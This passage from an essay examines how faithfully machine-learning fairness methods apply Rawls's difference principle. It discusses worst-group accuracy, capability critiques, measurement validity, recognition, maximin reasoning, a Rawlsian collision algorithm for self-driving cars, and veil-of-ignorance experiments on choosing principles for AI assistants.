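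Rawls also distinguished between an arrangement that is just but not the best possible and one that is unjust. Two models might both be 70% accurate for the minority, the worst-off group. More training would improve the first model for everyone. The developer of the second could raise the minority's accuracy to 75% by accepting lower accuracy for the majority. In Rawls's terms, the first model is just but could be better, while the second is unjust because the majority's advantage keeps the minority's accuracy lower than it could be. Worst-group accuracy is the same for both, so a developer can tell them apart only by also looking at the alternatives to each model.

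### Who counts as worst off

Rawls called defining the least fortunate group a "serious difficulty" and admitted that any definition would be somewhat arbitrary. He had in mind people who do badly in family origins, natural endowments and luck, all within the normal range. In practice, he suggested counting either everyone with the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone below half the median. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* notes that he later settled on the lowest income class and stressed that its members are full participants in society.

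The members of the worst-off group can also change from one arrangement to another. In an example of Otsuka's, mechanics earn $50,000 and mathematicians $75,000 in an economy built on information technology, and the figures are reversed in an industrial one. Rawls's principle is indifferent between the two economies, because "the least advantaged" means whoever is worst off in each. Otsuka thinks this neglects the mechanics, who can object that they would have earned more in the industrial economy. Worst-group loss follows Rawls here, since the developer identifies the worst-off group separately for each model. A developer who chooses one group at the start and protects it throughout departs from Rawls, though concern for those particular people might be a good reason to do so.

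An insurance example from the philosophical literature on algorithmic fairness shows what can go wrong. Customers jointly own an insurer and use an algorithm to decide which claims are valid. Let the premium be 10 and the loss that people insure against be 100:

| | With insurance | Without insurance |
|---|---|---|
| No loss, no claim | −10 | 0 |
| Loss, claim paid | −10 | −100 |
| Loss, claim wrongly refused | −110 | −100 |
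| No loss, false claim refused | −10 | 0 |
| No loss, false claim wrongly paid | +90 | 0 |

The worst result is −110 with insurance and −100 without it. If wrongly refused claimants are the least advantaged group, the difference principle forbids insurance, even if there is only one such mistake in a million claims.

The example avoids this problem by leaving misclassified people out when defining the groups. Everyone who remains ends up at −10, which they must prefer to the risk of losing 100, or they wouldn't have bought insurance. This is a sensible way to decide whether to have insurance, but it works less well for deciding how the algorithm should treat claims, because it ignores the people the algorithm has harmed.

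Rawls's focus on expectations suggests another way to avoid the absurd result, which is to define the least advantaged as people in a position that exposes them to mistakes, and not simply as those who turned out to suffer one. Suppose that every customer has a 10% chance of a loss, and that the algorithm wrongly refuses 2% of valid claims from city customers and 20% from rural ones. Insurance reduces a rural customer's chance of bearing the loss from 10% to 2%, so even rural customers have reason to want it. They still have a complaint, because a city customer's chance is only 0.2%. This definition therefore still takes the mistakes into account, but Rawls includes luck in his list of misfortunes, so his text doesn't settle the matter.

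Machine-learning papers do not always make this distinction. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* suggests that the least advantaged group in a classification task might consist mainly of misclassified cases, which is the definition that ruled out insurance.

### A hiring experiment labeled Rawlsian

Naser (2025), in *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning*, describes an experiment that has all three problems. Naser generated 1,500 imaginary job candidates, each with a gender, an ethnicity, a socioeconomic status, and a record of experience, education, test scores, skills and internships. To imitate discrimination, the generator subtracted points from the hiring scores of some groups, including women, non-binary people and candidates of low socioeconomic status, but subtracted none for being male.

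Naser compared five models. The first two were an ordinary random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and an ordinary neural network. The third kept the ordinary forest but afterwards changed the score a candidate needed to be hired. The last two, another forest and another neural network, included the groups' results in training. None used group membership to score candidates. Naser presents this exclusion as a veil of ignorance and the attention to badly served groups as the difference principle.

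| Model | Overall accuracy | Lowest group accuracy | Rise in "worst-off" hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 74–75% | 61.8% | – |
| Ordinary neural network | 74–75% | 61.8% | – |
| Forest, adjusted afterwards | 73.3% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| Forest, changed in training | 75.1% | 65.4% | 3.1% |
| Neural network, changed in training | about 73% | 64.4% | 22.8% |

Naser concludes that adjusting the forest afterwards was the most reliable way to operationalize the difference principle. This adjustment also reduced the gap in hiring rates between the best-off and worst-off groups by 151%, which means the gap reversed.

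These figures are less impressive than they look. The original gap was one percentage point, 23.5% against 22.5%, and the new gap is half a point in the other direction. Naser's formula allows a different threshold for each group, but the settings switch this off, and the model in effect lowered the threshold for everyone to about 0.30. The overall hiring rate rose from 23.2% to 34.0%, a 47% increase, so nearly all of the 48.7% rise came from hiring more people in general, which an employer with a fixed number of jobs couldn't do.

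The larger problem is that Naser identifies the worst off by accuracy, and the group with the lowest accuracy is men. The ordinary forest was right about 83.6% of women because the generator had marked them down so heavily that "reject" was usually the recorded answer. Men were closer to the borderline and harder to predict. So a method meant to help the least advantaged prioritized the one gender that suffered no discrimination, and men's hiring rate rose by 17.3 percentage points. Naser reports both facts but doesn't treat them as an objection.

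The rule also departs somewhat from Rawls's. The adjustment maximizes 0.7 times the lowest accuracy among the worst-served third of groups plus 0.3 times that third's average accuracy. A little averaging among the least advantaged is compatible with the group reading. But the search considers only thresholds that keep at least 90% of the original overall accuracy, which reverses Rawls's lexical priority by putting the average ahead of the worst off. The limit probably mattered little in this run, since overall accuracy hardly fell. The two models changed in training combine the groups' results with ordinary average loss, and the neural network adds a variance term. Rawls argued against maximizing a weighted average of the expectations of the more and less fortunate, because any weight on the more fortunate would "favor the more fortunate twice over".

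Finally, the experiment is about jobs, which fair equality of opportunity governs before the difference principle applies. Rawls held that positions must be open to all on a fair basis even if excluding some people would make everyone better off. The generator contains each candidate's score before the penalty, so Naser could quite easily have tested whether candidates with the same original score have the same chance of being hired, whatever their group. That would be closer to Rawls's principle, but strictly it would test formal equality of opportunity, since education and internships are qualifications that a rich family can help to provide. To test Rawls's version, Naser would have to start the simulation earlier, with talent and schooling, as RAWLSNET does.

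## Faithfulness to the measure: what is being distributed

Rawls wanted to distribute primary goods, but the auto-complete model of Hashimoto and colleagues distributes predictive accuracy, which is useful only to people who want help with typing. Lundgard says that machine-learning measures cover at most a very small part of Rawls's list of primary goods, and that they are more like income alone than like the whole list.

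A developer could fix that problem by distributing something closer to the list, such as loans or job offers. But many philosophers think Rawls's list is itself the wrong measure, and Lundgard argues that their criticism applies even more strongly to machine learning.

### Resources and capabilities

Amartya Sen started this debate in a 1979 lecture. Suppose two people have the same income, but one has a disability that is expensive to live with because buildings, buses and employers don't accommodate it. Measured by income, they are equally well off, but the disabled person can do much less with the money. Sen objected that measures like Rawls's count good things and leave out "what these good things do to human beings". He proposed measuring capabilities instead, such as being able to get to work or to talk with friends. His opponents, called resourcists, think justice should be concerned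 with the things people can possess or use.

Lundgard extends Sen's objection to machine learning in four steps:

1. Machine-learning measures are usually single numbers, such as a model's accuracy for one group. Income is also a single number.
2. These measures track means and not ends. People want an enjoyable conversation, and accurate suggestions are at best a way to get one.
3. Single numbers for means are easy to check and compare, but they leave out what different people can do with the means. In Lundgard's terms, they satisfy the publicity criterion, which requires that anyone can read and verify a measure. They fail the sensitivity criterion, which requires a measure to reflect differences in people's bodies, minds and social circumstances.
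4. Capability theorists accuse Rawls's primary goods of the same insensitivity. Primary goods are much broader than accuracy, so if the accusation damages Rawls, it damages machine learning more.

The comparison with Rawls in the last step can be defended, even though his list has many items rather than a single number. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that the difference principle forces Rawls back to income and wealth, since he needs a definite ranking to say who is worst off. Thomas Pogge, who defends Rawls, agrees that the principle needs a complete ranking that also shows how far apart people are. A training algorithm has the same need, because it can't raise the lowest score unless every group has a score.

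The third step is only partly right about accuracy. Suppose a company gives everyone the same predictive keyboard. Everyone is equal if we count keyboards, but comparing accuracy shows that the keyboard works badly for some people because of the way they write. This is the kind of difference that Sen said income hides. Accuracy therefore reflects how well a product fits its users' language, but not whether they want that kind of help or whether anything else stops them from benefiting.

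One could also keep the measure and change the rule so that disabled people get more of whatever is being distributed. Drawing on Elizabeth Anderson, Lundgard gives two reasons why this often fails. First, the extra money may not be enough to overcome a barrier, or an employer may refuse to adapt a workplace. Second, compensation can be insulting if it implies that disabled people are pitiable. Segregation, stigma and shunning are ways people treat each other, so extra resources alone are unlikely to end them.

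### Why resourcists want an insensitive measure

Resourcists such as Pogge and Erin Kelly think that a public standard of justice has to be somewhat insensitive to differences between people. A tax office can check two people's incomes from records. To find out whether they are equally able to take part in the life of their community, it would have to ask about their health, families and neighborhoods, and then compare answers that may have little in common. Asking is expensive and intrusive, and if citizens can't follow the comparison, they can't tell whether officials are treating them fairly.

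Resourcists add that a society can deal with special needs in other ways, such as extra payments for disability, age or unemployment. Rawls's higher-ranked principles also protect rights and opportunities directly, so the difference principle doesn't have to address every injustice.

This is a reasonable defense of Rawls, who could use a rough measure because the rest of his theory, and the rest of society, would make up for some of its gaps. But it does little to justify a rough measure in a keyboard or a hiring tool, because the company that makes the tool runs no welfare program and most developers have left out Rawls's higher-ranked principles.

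Rawls wanted to postpone the question of disability. He wrote in 1975 that such hard cases could "distract our moral perception" by making us think of distant people whose fate arouses pity. Sen answered that differences in need are neither rare nor distant, since everyone's needs vary with their health, age, climate, work and body size.

Capability theorists agree that a measure should be public, but they would accept a less strict standard. Richard Arneson, for example, argues that when we have to choose between improving people's capabilities and having a fully checkable measure, we should improve the capabilities.

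### Job tests that a screen reader can't read

Lundgard imagines a job site whose algorithm searches résumés and sends promising candidates a timed skills test. To counteract discrimination, it sends extra tests to candidates from legally protected groups. Disabled people are one such group. In 2018, 19% of American adults with a disability had a job, compared with 66% of those without a disability.

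Many blind people use a screen reader, software that turns on-screen text into speech or braille, and designers often fail to make tests compatible with it. Suppose the site sends one test each to 100 sighted and 100 blind candidates, all equally qualified, and 90 of the sighted candidates and 20 of the blind ones can complete it. If the site then sends every blind candidate a second test of the same kind, the blind candidates will have received 200 tests to the sighted candidates' 100, but only the same 20 will be able to complete them. No rule for distributing these tests can help the other 80, and a worst-group rule applied to the number of tests would now favor the sighted candidates.

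A compatible test might still be unfair if it is timed, since moving around a web page can take longer with a screen reader. But some blind people listen to text much faster than sighted people read it, so the same time limit could hurt a blind candidate on one test and help them on another.

The example less clearly counts against Rawls. His list includes opportunities, and a test that someone can't read is hardly an opportunity. A resourcist could say that the site counted the wrong resource. Lundgard expects this reply, and answers that the usual capability criticism would apply to whatever resource the site counted instead. That answer seems too hasty, because the number of tests that candidates could complete is as simple and public as the number they received, and it would expose the problem. But nobody would think of counting completable tests without first asking what blind candidates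 can do with a test, which was Sen's point. The example therefore shows that developers have to think about capabilities when they choose a measure, though not that the measure itself has to be complicated.

### What speakers of African-American English want

It is harder to say whether speakers of African-American English would benefit from a phone that predicts their dialect. Lundgard suggests that they might welcome an app that recognizes the dialect's words, since messaging apps often mark them as misspelled. Lundgard also suggests that speakers who use the dialect to celebrate a cultural difference and show solidarity might feel insulted if a company's product imitated it. In 2020, Lundgard called the question open because the evaluators in the auto-complete experiment were not identified as speakers of the dialect.

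*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans familiar with African-American English. For each of several uses, including auto-complete for emails and text messages, respondents could choose mainstream English, African-American English, automatic detection of the user's own style, a switch that let the user decide, or no preference. Most wanted either mainstream English or the switch. They preferred mainstream English for emails and were more willing to accept automatic detection for text messages.

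For *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 13 Black Americans who used writing tools, and heard many complaints about autocorrect. One person expected it to change "fleek" (as in "on fleek", meaning perfect) to "flake", and said of such tools that "it wasn't built for us". The researchers also asked participants to write some gossip as if texting a best friend, then had ChatGPT continue the story in the same style. One participant gave it an "A for effort". Another called it "almost disrespectful" and compared its language to old films from the 1970s. Others wanted tools to use more of the dialect. The sample was small, and mostly young and well educated, so it can't show how common each view is. But the comments suggest a distinction that accuracy misses between understanding a dialect and imitating it. A person may want a phone to understand her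 words, or at least leave them alone, without wanting it to talk like her.

A larger experiment, *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), tested a machine that does talk that way. It showed two short videos to 498 speakers of African-American English and asked them difficult questions about details. A simulated chatbot suggested answers, in their dialect for one video and in standard English for the other. Participants preferred the chatbot that used standard English, and trusted and relied on it more, although the researchers had predicted that they would trust the chatbot more when it used their dialect. This result is less relevant to auto-complete than the survey is, because auto-complete finishes a user's own sentence and doesn't address anyone.

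None of these studies gave speakers a more accurate keyboard to use in daily life, so whether one would benefit them is still an open question. But the assumption that a group always benefits from more accurate prediction of its dialect looks weaker than it did in 2018.

Accuracy for each individual might be a better measure. A perfect keyboard would suggest whatever its owner was about to type, including mainstream English in an email to a manager, which is close to what many of the survey's respondents wanted. Hashimoto and colleagues measured average performance across the whole dialect. According to *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of speech recognition research, the dialect varies with region, age and gender. A model could be accurate on average for the dialect and still fail older speakers in one region.

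### Whether accuracy measures a primary good

Social scientists have methods for checking whether a number measures what it should, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies them to machine learning. The paper starts from the construct, something that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. Researchers have to infer a construct from things they can observe, and their assumptions may be wrong. For example, some American health programs wanted to give extra care to the patients with the greatest needs, and estimated need from the cost of a patient's care. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

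We can test accuracy in the same way, by asking how well it measures the construct, a person's share of primary goods.

A measure has construct reliability if similar inputs give similar results, including at different times. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher whose official effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Accuracy is perfectly repeatable on the same test data, but on new data it can be quite unreliable for small groups. For example, a model might be right 95% of the time for the majority and 60% for the minority. If the developer checks one prediction each for 900 majority and 100 minority users, the typical sampling error is about 0.7 percentage points for the majority and 5 for the minority. A developer who follows the difference principle relies most on the score of the worst-off group, which is often the noisiest.

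Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects:

| Aspect of validity | Question | Accuracy as a primary good |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Somewhat, since it is a disadvantage to be misunderstood |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No, it leaves out rights, offices, income and self-respect |
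| Convergent | Does it agree with accepted measures of the same construct? | There is little reason to expect it to match income or legal rights |
| Discriminant | Does it avoid picking up other constructs? | No, it also reflects how predictable people are |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that went into no part of it? | It may predict who keeps using a product, but probably not much about their lives |
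| Hypothesis | Does it support what we believe about the construct? | No, some people do not want more of it |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | This depends on the product |

They stress that validity is a matter of degree, so a single bad answer doesn't make a measure invalid. But some of these answers are quite bad. Naser's hiring simulation illustrates the problem with discriminant validity. Bias against women made their results easier to predict, so anyone who treated accuracy as a benefit would have concluded that discrimination had made women better off.

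Hypothesis validity matters because Rawls assumed that everyone wants more primary goods. Some people Basoah and colleagues interviewed felt that African-American English should stay within their community, so they would not see a more skillful imitation of it as an improvement.

The consequences can also be worse than an unwanted suggestion. Lundgard points out that facial recognition is often less accurate for minorities, but that police can use a more accurate system to watch the same people more closely.

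The remedy for a faulty measure depends on whether it is invalid or unreliable. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), a paper on measuring bias in language technology, explains that an invalid measure may be reusable for another purpose, whereas an unreliable one may only need a better implementation. Accuracy is mostly invalid as a measure of primary goods. Developers can still use it to assess how well a model predicts, but collecting more data won't make it measure social advantage.

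The scores used in maximin training of chatbots need the same scrutiny, especially when a language model is the judge, as GPT-4 was for MaxMin-RLHF. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to the use of language models as judges.

Machine learning can also help find bad measures. *Towards a Just Theory of Measurement* (Andrus and Gilbert, 2019) discusses a tool that helps child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate. Officials can rarely confirm abuse directly, so the tool predicts whether someone will report the family again or whether the child will be taken into care. The children most in need of help may never appear in such data. Andrus and Gilbert suggest using models to check an institution's measures before anyone bases decisions on them. If a measure predicts outcomes for only some groups, it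 probably needs to change, and the institution should ask experts and the affected people how. For example, a job site could check whether test scores predict later performance as well for blind employees as for sighted ones.

Validity tests can show that accuracy is a poor measure of primary goods, but they can't settle the dispute between Rawls and Sen over whether primary goods are what we should be measuring. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes over fairness metrics are really about what fairness means, and that people should debate them openly as disputes about values.

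### Lundgard's process for measuring capabilities

Suppose a developer is convinced by Sen and wants to measure capabilities. Lundgard adapts a five-step process from earlier work by Murphy and Gardoni:

1. Together with the people the system affects, choose the capabilities that matter.
2. Choose one or more indicators for each capability. These can be numbers, ratings or written testimony.
3. Convert each indicator to an index from 0 (not achieved at all) to 1 (fully achieved). This step is optional, since testimony may be more useful as it is.
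4. Combine the indices, for example by averaging them.
5. Redesign the system until everyone reaches a baseline, then raise the baseline.

For the job site, Lundgard suggests that the capabilities might include completing a test and communicating with a human recruiter. Let us add being able to challenge an automated rejection, and invent some values:

| Capability | Sighted candidates | Blind candidates |
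|---|---|---|
| Complete the test without difficulty | 0.9 | 0 |
| Reach a human recruiter | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Challenge an automated rejection | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.6 |

If the baseline is 0.6, both groups reach it, even though no blind candidate can complete the test without difficulty. When the company raises the baseline to 0.65, it can bring blind candidates up to 0.67 by perfecting its help line and appeals process, without changing the test.

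Lundgard says such an average does not reduce to any single quantity, because no indicator takes priority. But a manager who sees only the 0.6 has lost the information the process was meant to collect. An average also lets a good help line make up for an unusable test, although the test is what leads to a job. It would be safer to set a baseline for each capability, or to multiply the indices instead of adding them, so that a zero on any index makes the result zero. The written testimony from step 2 would also help, since blind candidates would surely mention the test.

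The process looks better in the dialect case. Lundgard suggests that one relevant capability might be control over the app's predictions. Many of the people Sandoval and colleagues surveyed asked for this control when they chose a switch between African-American and mainstream English. A developer could have learned this from step 1, but not from any accuracy score.

Critics have three main objections to measuring capabilities, and each has some force here.

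The process needs a lot of information. The job site would have to know which candidates are blind, and they may have good reasons not to tell a prospective employer. Consultation is also slow and expensive. Lundgard answers that machine learning developers can afford a careful evaluation because their field is wealthy, and that they owe the public one because the field's benefits to society are unproven. That seems fair for a large hiring platform, but less so for a small charity that wants to sort its mail.

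Comparisons between groups also become uncertain. In the table, sighted candidates are ahead on one capability and blind candidates on two, so who is worse off depends on how the capabilities are weighted. If completing the test counts for half of the total and the other two capabilities for a quarter each, sighted candidates score 0.75 and blind candidates 0.45. If completing the test counts for only a tenth and the others for 45% each, the scores are 0.63 and 0.81, and sighted candidates are worse off. Training can't start until someone chooses these weights. Lundgard concedes that capability measures may be inadequate if the field insists on a complete ranking. These measures are easier to use for other decisions, such as how to redesign the test or whether to launch the site.

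The last objection is about who chooses the list. Sen leaves it to democratic discussion. Nussbaum has proposed ten core capabilities, including bodily health, play and control over one's environment, and Anderson would include whatever people need to function as equal citizens. If participants choose, they may undervalue things they have never been able to do or have, which philosophers call adaptive preferences. For instance, blind candidates who have always had to ask for help with online forms might not think to list being able to complete one alone. The company can also invite people to take part and then ignore them. Lundgard intends the discussion to protect minorities as well as majorities, and to be able to end in a decision not to build the system, which few companies seem likely to agree to in advance.

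Switching to capabilities would also not make a system more faithful to Rawls, because the capability approach is a rival theory. It is deliberately open-ended, which Lundgard counts as an advantage because people can adapt it to many situations. But this also makes it harder to show that someone has misapplied it. A critic can cite the passage in which Rawls ranks liberty above income, whereas a company that chose three convenient capabilities after a short consultation could say, with some justification, that it had followed Sen.

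### Recognition

Resourcists and capability theorists ask what people should have or be able to do. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, argue that chatbots and image generators raise a different question, because their main function is to express things. They constantly describe social groups, which can influence who is respected. Political philosophers call this a question of recognition.

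Engelmann and Susser rely mainly on the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who holds that justice requires arrangements that let all adults interact as peers. People need enough resources for this, and institutions that don't treat them as inferior. Fraser's example is a Black banker on Wall Street who can't get a taxi to stop for him. He has plenty of money, so his complaint is not about his share of resources.

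A defender of Rawls could reply that his list of primary goods already includes the social bases of self-respect, so a faithful measure would include recognition. Some philosophers treat respect and status as goods that a society distributes. Others, including Iris Marion Young, object that respect is a relationship between people and cannot be divided into shares. On either view, a system that distributes only accuracy leaves out respect.

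Engelmann and Susser argue that more accurate descriptions would not necessarily help. An image search for "doctor" once returned mostly men, and a search for "nurse" mostly women. This was roughly accurate at the time, but it may have reinforced the idea that women belong in the lower-status job. Members of a group also disagree about what represents them, and someone has to decide whose view counts. Engelmann and Susser would leave such questions to public debate, and they agree with Fraser that no algorithm can calculate the answer. They still accept inaccuracy as a warning sign. They also note that a speech recognizer that works poorly for speakers of a marginalized dialect may both deny them a useful resource and lower their standing.

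A numerical measure can miss this kind of harm. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when language models wrote in the dialect, they tended to produce stereotypes about Black people's upbringing. Yet their text was more positive in tone than human-written text. A developer who compared only tone would have concluded that the models treated the group well.

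## Whether the argument for the principle carries over with it

A developer could copy Rawls's rule exactly, apply it to a sensible measure, and still have no good reason to use it. Part of Rawls's argument for his principles relies on particular features of the choice his imagined parties face, and a choice between two versions of a phone app may have none of them.

The parties in the original position reason by maximin, but Rawls wrote that the rule is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". Someone who always followed it would never drive to a friend's party, because a fatal crash is worse than a dull evening at home.

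Rawls thought that three features of the original position make this much caution reasonable:

- The parties have no good way to estimate probabilities.
- They have little to gain above the minimum that maximin would secure for them.
- The alternatives could leave them with something intolerable.

For example, suppose the parties considered maximizing average utility instead. Any of them might turn out to belong to a religious minority that the majority wants to suppress, and they could not undo the choice later. If the gamble went well, they would be only somewhat richer than under Rawls's principles. In his later work, Rawls relied more on these small gains and intolerable losses than on the parties' lack of probabilities.

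### How much caution a decision deserves

Auto-complete has almost none of these features. A bad keyboard is annoying but tolerable, users still benefit from better suggestions above any minimum, and they can switch to another product. Hashimoto and colleagues did assume that the developer doesn't know how big each group is, so their problem includes some of the ignorance Rawls described, though he came to rely on that feature least.

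Suppose someone has to choose between models A and B from the earlier example without knowing which group she will be in. She knows that 90% of users belong to the majority, so A gives her the higher expected accuracy. She would choose B only if she gave the possibility of being in the minority about 32% of the weight in her decision instead of 10%, which is a lot of caution for a choice between keyboard models.

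National rules for AI come closest to Rawls's case, but only two of the three features clearly hold. Nobody can estimate the rules' long-term effects well, and a mistake could be terrible and hard to reverse. The other feature, having little to gain above a safe minimum, may not hold, because AI might also bring large benefits.

Medical systems can kill people, which is a good reason for caution but not necessarily for maximin. Hospitals can often estimate how frequently a system fails, and maximin ignores those estimates. If one diagnostic tool misses 2% of cancers and another misses 20%, the worst outcome is the same for both, so maximin gives no reason to prefer the safer one.

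A recommender system should sometimes take risks. If a user has visited ten impressionist museums, a very cautious system will suggest an eleventh. A more useful one will suggest something unfamiliar that she might hate, since she can always leave. Maximin would make a betting adviser useless, because any bet can lose the stake and not betting loses nothing, so the adviser would never recommend a bet. A sensible gambler might instead set aside an amount she can afford to lose and risk only that.

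Machines also make some low-stakes decisions thousands of times, such as whether a robot vacuum cleaner has found dust. Good and bad luck even out over so many decisions, so it makes sense to maximize the average result.

The economist John Harsanyi argued that even Rawls's own parties would not use maximin. He thought they should assume an equal chance of becoming anyone and maximize expected utility, which leads to the society with the highest average utility. In the four economies described earlier, a party who cared only about income and had an equal chance of joining each group would choose D, where the average is about 207,000, over C, where it is 90,000. Neuman (2026) concludes from this in *Justice After Identity* that hiding people's identities does not by itself give priority to the worst off, because the result also depends on assumptions about risk.

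Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi to an assumption called the continuity axiom. The axiom implies that a person would accept a small enough chance of a terrible outcome to get a good outcome instead of a middling one. People do this when they risk a fatal crash by driving across town for a better dinner. Lexical priority conflicts with the axiom because it allows no gain in income to make up for any loss of basic liberty. That reason for rejecting the axiom doesn't apply to the accuracy of a keyboard, so a follower of Rawls could side with Harsanyi about keyboards and still hold that liberty has priority.

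Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* argues from choices in the original position for an intermediate view, on which everyone's interests matter but those of the worse off matter more. In machine learning, this view would favor objectives that combine average loss with worst-group loss, rather than pure maximin.

Developers can still use Otsuka's defense of the difference principle, which doesn't depend on the failed maximin argument. That defense is about what it is reasonable to ask people to give up, and minority users could object to model A on those grounds without mentioning disasters or unknown probabilities. A developer who relies on this defense should say so instead of appealing to the veil of ignorance.

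### Who is behind the veil and what they know

Rawls had little trouble saying whom the parties represent, because his principles govern a whole society and everyone in it has a stake. It is harder to say who has a stake in one algorithm. Discussions of tools like COMPAS tend to count only the defendants, though future victims suffer if a court releases someone dangerous, taxpayers pay for needless imprisonment, and all citizens live with a justice system that may seem unfair. A hiring tool also affects an applicant's future colleagues, and a book recommender affects the authors it never suggests.

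Under maximin, the choice of who is behind the veil can determine the answer. If only defendants are there, the worst result may be a mistaken prison sentence, and the surest way to avoid it is to stop imprisoning people on the basis of predictions. If potential victims are also there, the worst result may be a killing by someone the court released, and the surest way to avoid that is to release nobody.

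Parties who know no probabilities also can't compare error rates, which many disputes about fairness concern. They couldn't distinguish a tool that makes a hundred false negatives for every false positive from one that does the reverse, and they couldn't object to the unequal false positive rates in the invented COMPAS example.

One solution is to use the original position only for broad questions, such as what a national AI law should protect, and to set error rates some other way. Another is to tell the parties the probabilities. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagined people choosing a constitution when they can't predict which side they will be on in later decisions. This "veil of uncertainty" allows knowledge of probabilities, so people behind it could compare error rates. But Buchanan and Tullock expected each person to choose the rules that maximize her own utility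 over a long series of decisions. That is closer to Harsanyi than to Rawls, so a developer who uses this veil can't assume that people behind it would choose the difference principle.

Rawls had his own way of letting information back in, the four-stage sequence. The parties choose the principles, then delegates write a constitution, legislators pass laws, and judges and officials apply the laws to particular cases. The veil lifts a little at each stage until everyone knows all the facts. Someone setting the error rates of a bail tool belongs near the end of this sequence, where the probabilities are known.

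This second repair is still Rawls's theory, because the principles stay the same throughout. That also means a developer can't go behind a veil and choose a new principle for her own product. She has to work within the principles and laws that the earlier stages produced, and for a bail tool these begin with the protection of liberty. The sequence doesn't lead directly to minimizing worst-group loss.

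### A collision algorithm for self-driving cars

Some developers use "veil of ignorance" to mean something much simpler than an original position. In Naser's hiring experiment, the veil only hid candidates' groups from the model. This may reduce bias, but Naser had already chosen the difference principle, so nobody chose a principle from behind the veil.

The philosopher Derek Leben made a more serious attempt to use Rawls's device in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). When a car can't avoid harming someone, the algorithm estimates each person's chance of surviving each action the car could take. It then chooses the action that a self-interested person would agree to in an original position. Leben borrows Rawls's assumption that this person would use maximin.

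Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog post about the proposal, gives an example. Four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car with one passenger. The car can slow down and hit them, or swerve into a wall:

| | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance | Lowest chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
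| Slow down | 99% | 5% | 5% | 1.19 |
| Swerve | 1% | 99% | 1% | 3.97 |

The algorithm finds the lowest chance under each action and picks the action where that chance is highest. Here the car slows down and hits the pedestrians, although this kills nearly three more people on average. If the 5% and the 1% were swapped, the car would swerve. When actions tie, the algorithm sets the tied values aside and compares the next lowest, which is roughly leximin. If the actions remain tied, it chooses at random.

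The reasons for maximin mostly don't apply in this case. The algorithm needs probabilities to run, so the parties know them. Death is an intolerable outcome, but maximin doesn't rule it out, since somebody will probably die either way. The parties also have a great deal to gain above a 5% chance of survival. A self-interested person with an equal chance of being any of the five would have a 24% chance of surviving if the car slowed down and a 79% chance if it swerved, so she would surely want it to swerve.

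Critics also question using the chance of survival as the measure. Survival may be a primary good, but it is less clear that a small chance of survival is one. Suppose it were certain that slowing down would kill all four pedestrians and that swerving would kill only the passenger. The worst result would be death in both cases, and leximin would break the tie by saving the four. So the difference between a 5% and a 1% chance of survival is enough for the algorithm to sacrifice four people to save one.

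Leben considers the objection that the algorithm rewards people for being fragile. A passenger without a seat belt might have a lower chance of surviving a crash, so the car would protect her first. He replies that these dilemmas are rare and that precautions are worth taking for all the other situations on the road, which seems right. Another objection is that the car kills more people than it has to. Leben replies that any rule gives strange results if a machine follows it consistently, and that this one might look better from behind a thick veil of ignorance. But a veil thick enough to help would have to hide how many people are on each side. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben also defends maximin for other machines, such as search and rescue drones.

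### What people choose behind a veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested what real people would choose. They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies and analyzed data from 2,101, after excluding those who misunderstood the instructions. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for money, with help from an AI assistant. The other three members were bots, although in most studies participants believed they were human. Some fields had far more trees than others.

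Each participant chose a principle for the assistant, which could either help the members with the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the richest. Some participants, selected at random, knew which field they had when they chose, and the rest did not.

| Study | People recruited | What was different | Effect of the veil on the odds of favoring the worst off |
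|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version, with no live harvesting | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 times as high |
| 3 | 891 | Live computer game | 2.2 times as high |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 times as high |
| 5 | 235 | "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | No significant effect |

The first figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, but the two large studies found a clear effect.

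After the round, each participant received a random new field and chose again, this time knowing which field it was. Some now had a selfish reason to switch principles. In the second study, 66% of those who had favored the worst off from behind the veil kept their choice anyway, compared with 30% of those who had known their position from the start. Participants who had chosen to maximize the harvest were no more likely to keep their choice if they had made it behind the veil (29%, compared with 33% of those who had known their position).

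The experiment suggests that a veil can help a group choose rules for an AI system less selfishly. It gives much less support to Rawls's argument for maximin. The parties in his argument look after their own interests, and only their ignorance makes the outcome fair. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness in explaining their choices accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. They gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been rationalizing. Still, nobody needed maximin to protect them from a serious loss, because the maximum harvesting bonus was £1.50.

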